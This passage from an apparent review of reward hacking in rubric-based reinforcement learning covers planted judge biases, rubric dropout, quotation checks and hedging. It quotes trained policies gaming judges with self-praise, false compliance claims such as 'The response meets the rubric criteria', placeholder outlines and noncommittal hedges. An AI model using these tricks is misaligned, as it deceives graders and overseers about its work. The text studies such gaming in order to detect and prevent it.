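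Even when a judge grades these criteria correctly, the policy learns to insert phrases and headings. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found grading errors in both their training judges, which sometimes accepted a general statement on the right topic in place of a specific claim.

### Planting a preference in the judge

Ordinary training runs make poor experiments on this process. A real judge has many preferences at once, nobody has a complete list of them, and no one knows exactly when the policy began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a preference of their own choosing to the reward. They call the set-up CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Its reward is

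$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\cdot\text{bonus}$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score on the rubric, between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for the planted pattern and sets the bonus to 1 if the response contains it and to 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see which part the policy is improving. Both judges were the same model, Qwen3.5-27B.

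In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the pattern was worth as much as half the rubric's points. A response that earned 40% of the points and contained the pattern got a reward of 0.9, while a response that earned 80% without the pattern got 0.8.

The unbiased judge is also a language model and may have biases that the researchers did not plant. To check its scores, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

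The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints that a response has to follow. In each domain they planted four preferences, one per run:

- **Lexical:** certain words. The VerInstruct policy learned to use "empower" and related words, and the HealthBench policy learned to close with "feel free to ask" or something similar.
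- **Tone:** blessing phrases and other polite or reassuring closings.
- **Format:** a rigid three-part structure, for example exactly three section headings.
- **Self-praise:** statements that commend the response itself.

The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight settings. Typically the reward kept climbing while the unbiased score levelled off or fell.

Wang and colleagues defined the start of gaming as the first step that met two conditions. The average reward had to exceed the average unbiased score by a margin of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. With a bonus of 0.5, this means that 16%, 20% or 24% of responses received the bonus. The pattern also had to appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring responses. Each of the 12 combinations of thresholds gives a candidate starting step. The table lists the most common candidate, the full range, and an odds ratio explained below.

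| Training data | Preference | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not gamed | – | – |
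| HealthBench | Format | not gamed | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the last two patterns were simply too rare. A policy seldom ends an instruction-following task with a blessing, and seldom answers a complex medical question in a rigid format. They expect that longer training would eventually have turned up both, but they did not test this. (They also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the onset.)

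### Why some preferences took longer to find

The earliest and latest onsets are 410 steps apart. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each pattern relates to good answers early in training. They counted a response as good if its unbiased score was above 0.5, and they computed an odds ratio from the responses of the first 60 steps:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Among the good responses, $a$ contain the pattern and $b$ do not. Among the poor ones, $c$ contain it and $d$ do not. A ratio of 1 means the pattern is equally common in good and poor responses. The ratio would be 0.53 if the pattern appeared in about 5% of good responses and 9% of poor ones.

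The three patterns with the highest ratios had the earliest onsets, and the two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. The proposed explanation is that when a pattern occurs mostly in poor responses, its bonus has to outweigh their lower rubric scores before the pattern increases the policy's reward. When the pattern is as common in good responses, the policy can get the bonus without a lower rubric score.

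The results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' summary, which says that biases entangled with the true reward are easier to discover. No ratio is higher than 1.09, so none of the patterns reliably accompanied good answers. The contrast is between patterns unrelated to quality and patterns that mostly came with poor answers. Gaming also began in the HealthBench tone run only eight steps after the 60-step window closed, so that run's ratio may already reflect some of the bonus's effect.

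Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench lexical run and the VerInstruct format run with other bonus sizes, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 and 1.0. Over the first 30 steps, the lexical pattern had the lower odds ratio at every bonus size (0.77 to 0.81, against 0.93 to 1.07 for the format). The theory implies that it should have taken longer to find, but its onset came 183 to 210 steps earlier. The two runs used different data, so they are not a clean comparison. Still, the odds ratio cannot be the whole explanation. It also leaves out how common a pattern is, which Wang and colleagues cite to explain the two settings without gaming.

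Larger bonuses brought the onset forward, from step 133 to 91 and then 70 for the lexical pattern, and from step 316 to 301 and then 262 for the format.

The second finding is that a pattern usually spreads quickly once gaming has begun. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the three-part format. Wang and colleagues suspected that a small model has trouble producing such a strict structure, so they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each pattern 300 times. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical pattern, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format.

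The runs with other bonus sizes fit this explanation. The lexical pattern went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 to 29 steps. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and more than tripling the bonus made almost no difference. A bigger reward may not help much if the policy can't reliably produce the pattern. Alternatively, training may have been making the answers more structured regardless of the planted preference, which would also explain why the bonus size made so little difference. Only one of the four patterns was hard to produce, so the finding rests on a single case.

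### What the planted preferences cost

After training, Wang and colleagues tested each policy on the skill it was trained for. For VerInstruct, they used IFBench, a benchmark of precise instruction following.

| Policy | IFBench (trained on VerInstruct) | HealthBench (trained on HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted preference | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 44.4 |
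| Format | 27.3 | – |
| Tone | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three policies that gamed the VerInstruct reward became worse at following instructions than the model they started from. In medicine the damage varied more. The unbiased run scored 4.6 points above the starting model, the lexical policy 1.6 above and the tone policy 0.4 above, while the self-praise policy scored 6.7 points below. A habit as harmless as a friendly closing sentence can therefore eliminate nearly all the benefit of training, because the policy can raise its reward without improving the answer.

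The damage might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, higher than both the untrained model (10.3) and the policy trained without a planted preference (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it learned also mislead the benchmark's judge. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, every gamed run scored lower than the unbiased one.

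A real judge is unlikely to have a single preference that is worth half the rubric score and that it applies nearly every time. Models should take longer to exploit smaller or less consistent preferences, and they may never learn to exploit some, like the half-reliable trigger in the arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize. CHERRL's step counts are therefore a poor guide to when gaming begins in ordinary training.

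### Template answers under an ordinary judge

Yang and colleagues' policies drifted towards surface features even though the researchers had planted nothing to encourage this. In their baseline medical run, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2%. Well after that peak, in the last 200 steps, the policy was collecting about 98% of the available points on its training prompts.

Late in training, the responses to science questions consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran until they hit the length limit. The policy's entropy, which measures how much its word choice varies, was also lower than in runs that avoided some of the decline. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini judged that the science answers met 89.5% of the criteria on new questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, gave them credit for only 46%. Claude gave credit where GPT-4o-mini did not on 0.1%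 of criteria.

These observations do not show which features earned the credit. Headings and lists may have satisfied the structural criteria, while the judge's general leniency may account for the rest. Developers use this judge in practice, but the cause has to be inferred from what the responses look like, whereas in CHERRL the cause is certain but artificial.

### Dropping criteria at random

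Yang and colleagues blame the decline partly on fixed criteria, because a shortcut that satisfies a criterion at one training step will satisfy it at every later step. Their remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, removes randomly chosen criteria from the reward each time the policy trains on a prompt. It is named after dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

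If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

with the weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ as before. A single setting, $f$, determines the fraction to drop, and at least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no cost, and evaluation always uses every criterion.

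All responses in a group share the same selection of criteria, called a mask. Otherwise, GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two identical responses meet only the first three. If one response were scored on criteria 1 to 3 and the other on 4 to 6, the first would get a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The update would then encourage one and discourage the other, even though they are identical. With a shared mask, they always get the same reward. The mask changes the next time the prompt comes up.

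Dropout does not change which responses the reward favours on average. Let $u$ be a response's lead over its group's average, in rubric points, and $\delta_k$ the part of a point by which its verdict on criterion $k$ exceeds the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

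Dropping criteria at random shrinks every response's average lead by the same factor, which GRPO's rescaling removes. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two responses both lead by 10 points, the first because of one criterion and the second because of ten criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 5 on average. The first response's lead is either 0 or 10, a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Training should therefore progress more steadily towards answers that are better in many respects.

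Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, and it doesn't account for templates. In this calculation, a layout of headings and lists that wins credit on ten criteria at once is equivalent to a broadly better answer, so the added noise would do little to discourage it.

### What dropout gained and what it left

The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun. The medical test is HealthBench-Hard. The science test is ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, excluding prompts that also appear in the training data.

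| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the largest policy's score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. If the reference judge is right, false credits also fell, from 40.4% to 37.2% of all test criteria in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The policy's reward on the full training rubrics hardly changed.

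The medical gains may be partly luck, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. They repeated ordinary dropout with the same settings in one case, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy at 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The baseline scored 23.2%, so the second run showed no gain, but only the first run appears in the comparison. The 3.1-point difference between the runs is also larger than the 2-point gain of the 8-billion-parameter policy. The science results are more convincing because every science run with dropout beat its baseline, and the largest gain was more than twice the difference between the two medical runs.

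The improvement was greatest on criteria that require substance. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons at step 600, against 41.9% without dropout. The difference was only about 4 points on criteria that require an example. In medicine, scores barely changed on criteria about communication but rose from 31.3% to 44% on criteria about adapting to the patient's context. This pattern is consistent with the baseline policy giving up content while keeping its presentation.

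Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The policies with dropout stayed ahead in longer runs of two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few steps.

The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout. Without dropout, the largest science policy reached 67.5% near step 200, about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a stronger judge would gain more by keeping the version from the peak than by using dropout. Dropout is useful mainly if nobody can tell when the peak has passed, or if training has to continue for other reasons.

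Yang and colleagues tried fractions from 20% to 60% on the medical data. The late scores differed from the baseline by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points. They attribute the loss at 60% to the remaining criteria no longer covering every aspect of quality. That is plausible, but the differences are small and irregular enough that chance could account for most of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It scored 27.0%, below the baseline's 28.2%, and had the highest rate of false credit of any medical run at that size. One possible reason is that a shortcut used by only some responses creates this kind of difference, so the method would increase the reward for it. However, they used a simplified version of POW3R and the result comes from a single run, so it is not conclusive.

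### Near-duplicate criteria

Randomly dropping criteria works poorly when several of them state the same requirement. In the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, three criteria concern the upper age limit. At a dropout rate of 50%, all three are dropped only about one time in eight, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same sentence. In a set of saved science responses, dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria mostly gave the same verdicts as the dropped ones.

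*Block Dropout*, also from Yang and colleagues, removes similar criteria together. Before training, a small language model converts the text of each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Criteria with close enough numbers form a block, either directly or through a chain of similar criteria. Because a long chain can link requirements that share little more than a topic, the method splits any block that grows too large back into single criteria. During training, it drops whole blocks until about half the rubric's weight is gone. A requirement that appears in three criteria of one block then disappears about half the time, instead of about one time in eight if each criterion were dropped separately.

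In the published comparison, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in both domains at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, and reduced false credits each time. The largest gain, for the medical policy with 4 billion parameters, is the least secure. There were two runs of each method for that policy, and Yang and colleagues compared the later ones, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout 23.1%. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead, with 26.2% against 25.1%. The other five comparisons each rest on one run per method.

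Grouping criteria by meaning still misses some shortcuts. A judge may wrongly credit two unrelated criteria, such as one about dosage and one about side effects, because of the same tidy heading. Grouping by meaning would put those criteria in separate blocks. Yang and colleagues tried grouping criteria by how often their verdicts agreed, which might catch such cases, but they tested this only on saved responses, not in training.

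Other methods change the criteria or the grading instead. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system for training research assistants, which adds penalties for new shortcuts as they emerge during training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) checked for placeholder headings more directly. When it regraded suspicious responses, the judge had to quote the text supporting each credit, and the credit was void if the quotation was only a heading.

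*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods such as dropout leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes fixing the rubric before training starts. For example, if half the criteria are dropped each time a question comes up, the criterion for the exact phrase "ligament laxity" still applies about half the time. An answer that includes the phrase then earns the points whether or not it explains what the phrase means.

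## Claiming that a criterion is met instead of meeting it

A *compliance claim* is a statement in a response that the response contains certain content, reaches a certain length or satisfies the rubric. For example, when a criterion requires the derivation of a formula, a policy can write "the full derivation appears above". Writing that sentence takes none of the skill needed to derive the formula, yet some judges accept it as evidence that the derivation exists. Compliance claims can be true, but they become a way of gaming the reward when the judge gives credit for the claim whether or not the content is there.

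Claims are a convenient shortcut because they hardly depend on the question: "this response is accurate, complete and clearly organized" fits nearly every prompt.

### Why judges accept claims

The training judge in *OPD Before RL*, Qwen3-32B, received the conversation and a numbered list of criteria, and had to return true or false for each one without explanation. Such a judge doesn't have to find a derivation before giving credit for it. A claim may also resemble the criterion more closely than the real content does. For example, "this answer derives the partition function" repeats the criterion "derives the partition function" almost word for word, while an actual derivation is mostly equations that the judge would have to follow.

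Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. The first version deleted everything that satisfied a given criterion and kept the general statements, and the second did the reverse. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the first versions and 93.1% of the second. GPT-5.4-mini gave credit to 69.8% and 95.0%.

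The 82% is not an exact error rate, because some of the original credits were probably false, leaving the first edit nothing to delete, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the content in other responses. But if GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had depended mainly on the required content, the results of the two edits should have differed by much more than 11 percentage points.

Judges can look far more reliable on text that no policy has optimized. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave yes-or-no verdicts on 180 constructed responses whose correct verdicts were known. It erred on 4.72% of them, mostly by accepting something it should have rejected.

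### Self-praise and notes on compliance

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave an early report of this behaviour in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on tasks such as creative writing, emotional support and instruction following, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first runs, which targeted only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined the responses with unusually high rewards and grouped the recurring patterns.

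They then built a filter for two of these patterns. One is an opening sentence that praises the user's question, which is flattery rather than a claim to have met a criterion. The other is praise for the response itself, such as calling it "a well-structured and comprehensive response" or saying that it follows the latest guidelines. A response with either pattern scores zero, whatever its other merits.

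Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable with the filter and could run longer, but they give no figures for how often the patterns occurred before and after. The filter's instructions also cover only words of praise, so "the derivation appears in section 2" would pass even if section 2 were empty.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found claims that addressed the rubric more directly. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the policy added sentences such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave undeserved rewards. The criteria in this task restate the user's instructions, so the prompt already contained the requirements that the policy had to claim to meet.

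Their first countermeasure was a better judge. They trained another copy of Llama 4 Maverick on human experts' verdicts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its agreement with the experts rose from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. The second was to add two criteria to every rubric:

- the response is clean, without artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation"
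- the response is complete, so that its last sentence does not break off

Because the reward was all-or-nothing, failing either of the added criteria reduced it to zero. The two criteria therefore worked much like the filter in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. In a weighted sum of thirty criteria, failing them would have lowered a response's score by only a few points.

One of their examples shows why the second criterion was necessary. A teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the added criteria wrote five jokes and followed each with a note listing the requirements it met. It then added a paragraph on how the set as a whole met them, revised one joke, and repeated the entire set until the text broke off. The policy trained with the added criteria wrote only the five jokes. Most of the notes in the first response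 are true, but they don't help the teacher, who can already see that a joke mentions the number 5.

He et al. conclude that the added criteria fully solved the problem. Their published evidence consists of examples, and one suggests that the fix was incomplete. The user asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge wrote an invitation, announced "Total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrote it over and over. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote a single clean invitation with ten exclamation points. In this case, the improved judge removed the false claim but did not get the policy to follow the instruction.

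### Two warm starts from the same teacher

*OPD Before RL* measures how common compliance claims became and how much of the reward depended on them. It compares two kinds of *warm start*, a training stage that prepares the policy for reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, the policies were Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The teacher had access to the rubric in both warm starts, but the policy never did.

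In the first warm start, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher writes four finished answers to each prompt and the policy learns to reproduce them. The second is on-policy distillation, the "OPD" of the title. Here the policy writes its own response, and at every token the teacher predicts what should come next. Training brings the policy's predictions closer to the teacher's by minimizing

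$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the rubric and $y_{<t}$ the policy's text so far. $\pi_T$ stands for the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The rubric appears only on the teacher's side. The policy learns how a reader who knows the rubric would continue each of its half-finished sentences, but it never copies a complete answer by the teacher.

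The researchers trained two policies with GRPO on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B, one after a warm start with SFT and the other after a warm start with distillation. They searched the policies' responses to science questions from RubricHub for certain words and phrases, and flagged any response that contained a mention of the rubric or a statement that the response was correct, well structured, long enough or numerically complete. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, they flagged 75.2% of the responses from the SFT policy and 1.7% of those from the distilled policy.

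### Regrading the claims

The researchers then had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged responses again. They told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported any credit it gave. The unflagged responses kept their original scores. The last row of the table comes from a separate run, described below, in which the policy wrote outlines rather than claims.

| Policy | Step | Flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
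|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT warm start | 600 | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation warm start | 600 | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| SFT warm start, different teacher instruction | 896 | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The first policy lost more than half of its reward. Only the flagged responses could lose points, so they must have lost an average of about 0.57 each.

The small decrease in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 1.7% of the distilled policy's responses were flagged. Even if every flagged response had dropped from a perfect score to zero, the average would have fallen by only about 0.017. The decrease therefore mostly reflects how few responses contained the listed phrases, and it doesn't show that the other 98.3% deserved their credit. The stricter instructions may also have removed credit that some flagged responses had earned. Regrading a sample of unflagged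 responses in the same way would help to settle both questions.

In another comparison, which doesn't have this limitation, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to 500 held-out science questions, with quotations required for criteria about content. The distilled policy still scored higher, but by far less. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.829 against 0.815, and with 3 billion, 0.735 against 0.682. GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge, and its instructions let it withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that the response was gaming the rubric. The answers may also come from a different stage of training. Whatever the reason for the smaller differences, the gap between 0.404 and 0.889 does not measure how much better distillation is in general.

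One published pair of responses shows what the original judge accepted. The task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution and partition function for a system with a minimum-separation constraint. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of the system at a given temperature, and the partition function $Z$ is the sum that makes these probabilities add up to 1.

The SFT policy wrote that its answer first presents the count of arrangements, then the partition function, and finally derives the distribution. It added that the argument is factual, that each section has a clear label and that the answer is at least 7,000 words long. It closed with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response a score of 1.000. The distilled policy wrote out a formula for the partition function,

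$$Z=\sum_{\{n_i\}}e^{-\beta\sum_i n_i\epsilon_i}$$

restricted the sum to arrangements that respect the minimum separation, and gave the probability of each arrangement as $e^{-\beta E}/Z$. Here $n_i$ is the number of particles in state $i$, $\epsilon_i$ the energy of that state, $E$ the total energy and $\beta$ the inverse temperature. This response scored 0.648.

The claim about length was almost certainly false. In the study's standard settings, the judge could process at most 8,192 tokens at once, including the question and the rubric, and 7,000 English words usually take up more than that.

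Once responses can earn full marks by claiming to meet the criteria, the reward may no longer correct the policy. At step 600, in 41.2% of the groups from the SFT policy, all eight responses to the prompt received full rubric credit. In these groups the rubric gave GRPO no signal favoring a real answer over an empty one, although other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, could still differ between responses.

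### What the warm start explains

The researchers suggest that the SFT policy learned from the teacher to claim that criteria were met. The teacher had been told to maximize the rubric score, so its answers may have included such assurances alongside the content, and the policy would have learned to imitate both. Reinforcement learning would then have favoured the assurances, because they were easier to produce and the judge accepted them. The distilled policy may have picked up fewer assurances because it never had to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher.

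This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The teacher also had instructions not to mention the rubric or the scoring, yet the policy explicitly mentioned the rubric. Perhaps the teacher sometimes did not follow these instructions, or perhaps the policy first produced the wording during reinforcement learning. Counting the claims in the teacher's answers would help distinguish these possibilities. Training a policy on the same answers with the claims removed would be a more direct test.

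A separate run suggests that the instruction to maximize the score is less important than it seemed. In this run, the teacher was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric. After an SFT warm start on these answers, the policy learned a different trick during reinforcement learning: it wrote instructions for an answer instead of the answer. One question asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation. The policy's response contained instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, but it did neither, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30 points.

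The researchers looked for such outlines by flagging responses with at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This rule also flags legitimate step-by-step advice, so not all of the 42.6% were gaming the rubric. Still, regrading cut the average score nearly in half. A teacher asked for complete answers probably wrote few outlines, so imitation explains this run less well than it does the first.

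Compliance claims can also appear without a teacher that has seen the rubric. When He and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama 4 Maverick, they still found such claims. In the CHERRL experiments, researchers planted a reward for self-praise, and self-praise spread. In all these cases, the model was rewarded for the claim itself.

The two warm starts differed in other ways that may have mattered. On medical questions, the SFT policies had less varied word choice than the distilled ones and improved less during reinforcement learning. When a policy isn't improving its answers much, a shortcut may add more to its reward. The results support distillation as the safer warm start in these experiments but don't show which of its features prevented the claims.

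### Requiring a quotation

The simplest countermeasure is to warn the judge. *RubricArmor* instructs the judge to grade the actual answer "rather than claims of compliance" and to state a concrete reason before its verdict. A warning works only if the judge follows it. *Quotation-based grading* goes further by requiring the judge to copy out the passage that supports each credit, so that a program can check whether the passage exists.

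*OPD Before RL* uses two versions of this method. In the first, Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged responses, and the researchers cancelled a credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or called for an answer without giving one. In the second, GPT-4o-mini read each response with numbered lines and gave two verdicts on each criterion, one as an ordinary judge would and one ignoring any claim that the criterion was met. It had to cite the line numbers of its evidence, and a script checked that each quotation matched the cited line exactly, including punctuation and capital letters.

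Checking the quotations removed little credit. The SFT policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.422 when Qwen3-32B regraded under the new instructions, and the checks lowered it only to 0.404. But the new instructions both warned the grader about claims and required it to quote passages. Having to look for a passage may have changed many verdicts before any quotation was checked, so these figures do not separate the effects of quoting and the warning.

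One reason to leave the final decision to a program is that a judge model could notice that a response only claims to meet a criterion and still give it credit. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a similar failure. A language model that reviewed research records identified a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. The paper recommends that models report findings and that a fixed rule compute the verdict.

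A judge may find the right passage but copy one word wrong. If the program requires an exact match and cancels the credit, the policy loses points for the judge's mistake. *SoK* (2026) proposes a design for grading legal answers that treats a failed quotation check as a system error, never as a deduction. In training, the judge could grade the criterion again instead, which would take more compute. Quotations are also longer than bare verdicts. Qwen3-32B was limited to 512 output tokens when it supplied the training rewards, which would leave little room for quotations on a long rubric.

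### What a quotation check lets through

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the response but not that it satisfies the criterion. For example, the sentence "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" would pass every mechanical check because it is quoted exactly and is neither a heading nor an instruction to the reader. Only the judge could recognize that it contains no derivation.

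Many of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified would pass for the same reason. In the most common kind, the response met only part of a compound criterion, and the judge could quote that part accurately. When the judge counted implied content as stated, it could quote the sentence that implied it. Requiring a separate quotation for each part of a criterion might reduce the first kind of error, but the judge would still have to decide whether each passage is sufficient.

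For other criteria, such as whether an answer is well organized or free of false statements, no single passage can serve as proof. GPT-4o-mini could mark the evidence for these as "whole response" and leave the quotation blank. This exception is hard to avoid, but it exempts generic criteria about organization and clarity from the quotation check, and those criteria are easy to game. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, assign each criterion a type of evidence in advance and check the judge's citations by the rule for that type. They tested their method on essays, summaries and other existing texts, not on responses from a policy trained to pass the checks.

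*OPD Before RL* has the same gap, since it used quotations to evaluate policies, not to reward them. A policy trained against a quotation check might learn to write real content, which is one source of good quotations. It might also learn to write short, quotable sentences that only sound like content.

Fan and Yoon changed the training reward. Their judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the response and other permitted evidence support it. The response earns the lowest of the three.

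One of their examples shows what the second score adds. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit. That sentence could pass a quotation check, but separately asking the judge whether the response contains the question gives it a second chance to notice that the question is missing.

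Removing these checks, along with a related limit on unsupported claims elsewhere in the response, lowered the final policy's score by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 points on a dental imaging benchmark. Each configuration had only one run, so chance could explain part of either difference. All three scores also come from the same judge, so a persuasive claim could raise them all at once.

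Fan and Yoon therefore added a reward that does not depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the policy's response and takes a multiple-choice quiz on facts that a good answer should contain. The quiz includes only questions that the small model could not answer without the response. A sentence claiming that the response states the right dose does not help the small model choose between four doses. Writing the quiz requires reference answers or annotations. The method also rewards only facts that fit a multiple-choice question, so a response could do well by listing facts without connecting them.

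## Hedging and generic advice that earn credit for conflicting criteria

A response can earn undeserved credit even if none of its sentences are false or empty. Suppose a parent asks whether a feverish child needs to see a doctor today, and the response explains that some fevers call for same-day assessment while many children recover well at home. Both statements are true, and a judge could quote either one as evidence that the response met a criterion, but the parent still doesn't know whether to take the child to a doctor.

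*Hedging* means qualifying a position or offering alternatives to it. Hedging is often right because the facts are uncertain or the question leaves something out. It becomes rubric gaming when the policy learns to avoid taking a position because noncommittal answers score higher.

### When a hedge earns more than a commitment

Suppose the rubric for the fever question has two criteria worth 5 points each, "recommends same-day assessment" and "reassures that home care is enough". A response that commits to either position earns 5 of the 10 points, while one that mentions both may earn all 10. If one such hedge earns all 10 in a GRPO group with three committed responses, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update then discourages the correct answer as strongly as the wrong one.

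A strict judge might not give the hedge credit for either criterion. If the judge grants each credit with probability $q$, the hedge earns $10q$ points on average, so hedging is the better strategy when $q$ exceeds one half.

A careful expert would not put both criteria into one rubric. But hedging can also pay when each rubric rewards only one position, because the policy doesn't see the rubric and may be unable to tell which position that is. Among prompts that look alike to the policy, let $p$ be the share whose rubrics reward same-day assessment, while the rest reward home care. Always recommending assessment earns the credit with probability $p$, and always recommending home care earns it with probability $1-p$. Hedging pays when

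$$q>\max(p,\,1-p)$$

If rubrics are equally likely to reward either position, hedging earns more than committing to one only if the judge credits hedges more than half the time. If 90% of the rubrics reward assessment, the judge has to credit hedges more than 90% of the time. Hedging therefore helps most when the policy is least able to predict which position a rubric rewards, and it helps less as the policy learns to tell the cases apart.

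Early in training, a hedge can be reinforced at a lower credit rate, because GRPO compares a response with the average of its group rather than with the best available strategy. A policy that recommends assessment half the time and home care the other half earns the credit half the time, whatever $p$ is. A hedge that the judge credits 60% of the time would then become more common at first, even if $p$ were 0.8. It should become less common later, as the policy recommends assessment more often.

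Penalties change the calculation. Suppose each rubric also deducts 5 points for recommending the opposite course, and the judge applies this penalty to a hedge with probability $r$. Under the scoring formula of Mahmoud's group, the right commitment earns 1, the wrong one 0 and the hedge $(1+q-r)/2$ on average, so hedging pays when

$$q-r>|2p-1|$$

Hedging gives no advantage at any value of $p$ if the judge detects both halves of the hedge equally often. But if the judge grants the credit 90% of the time and applies the penalty only 50% of the time, hedging is advantageous whenever $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

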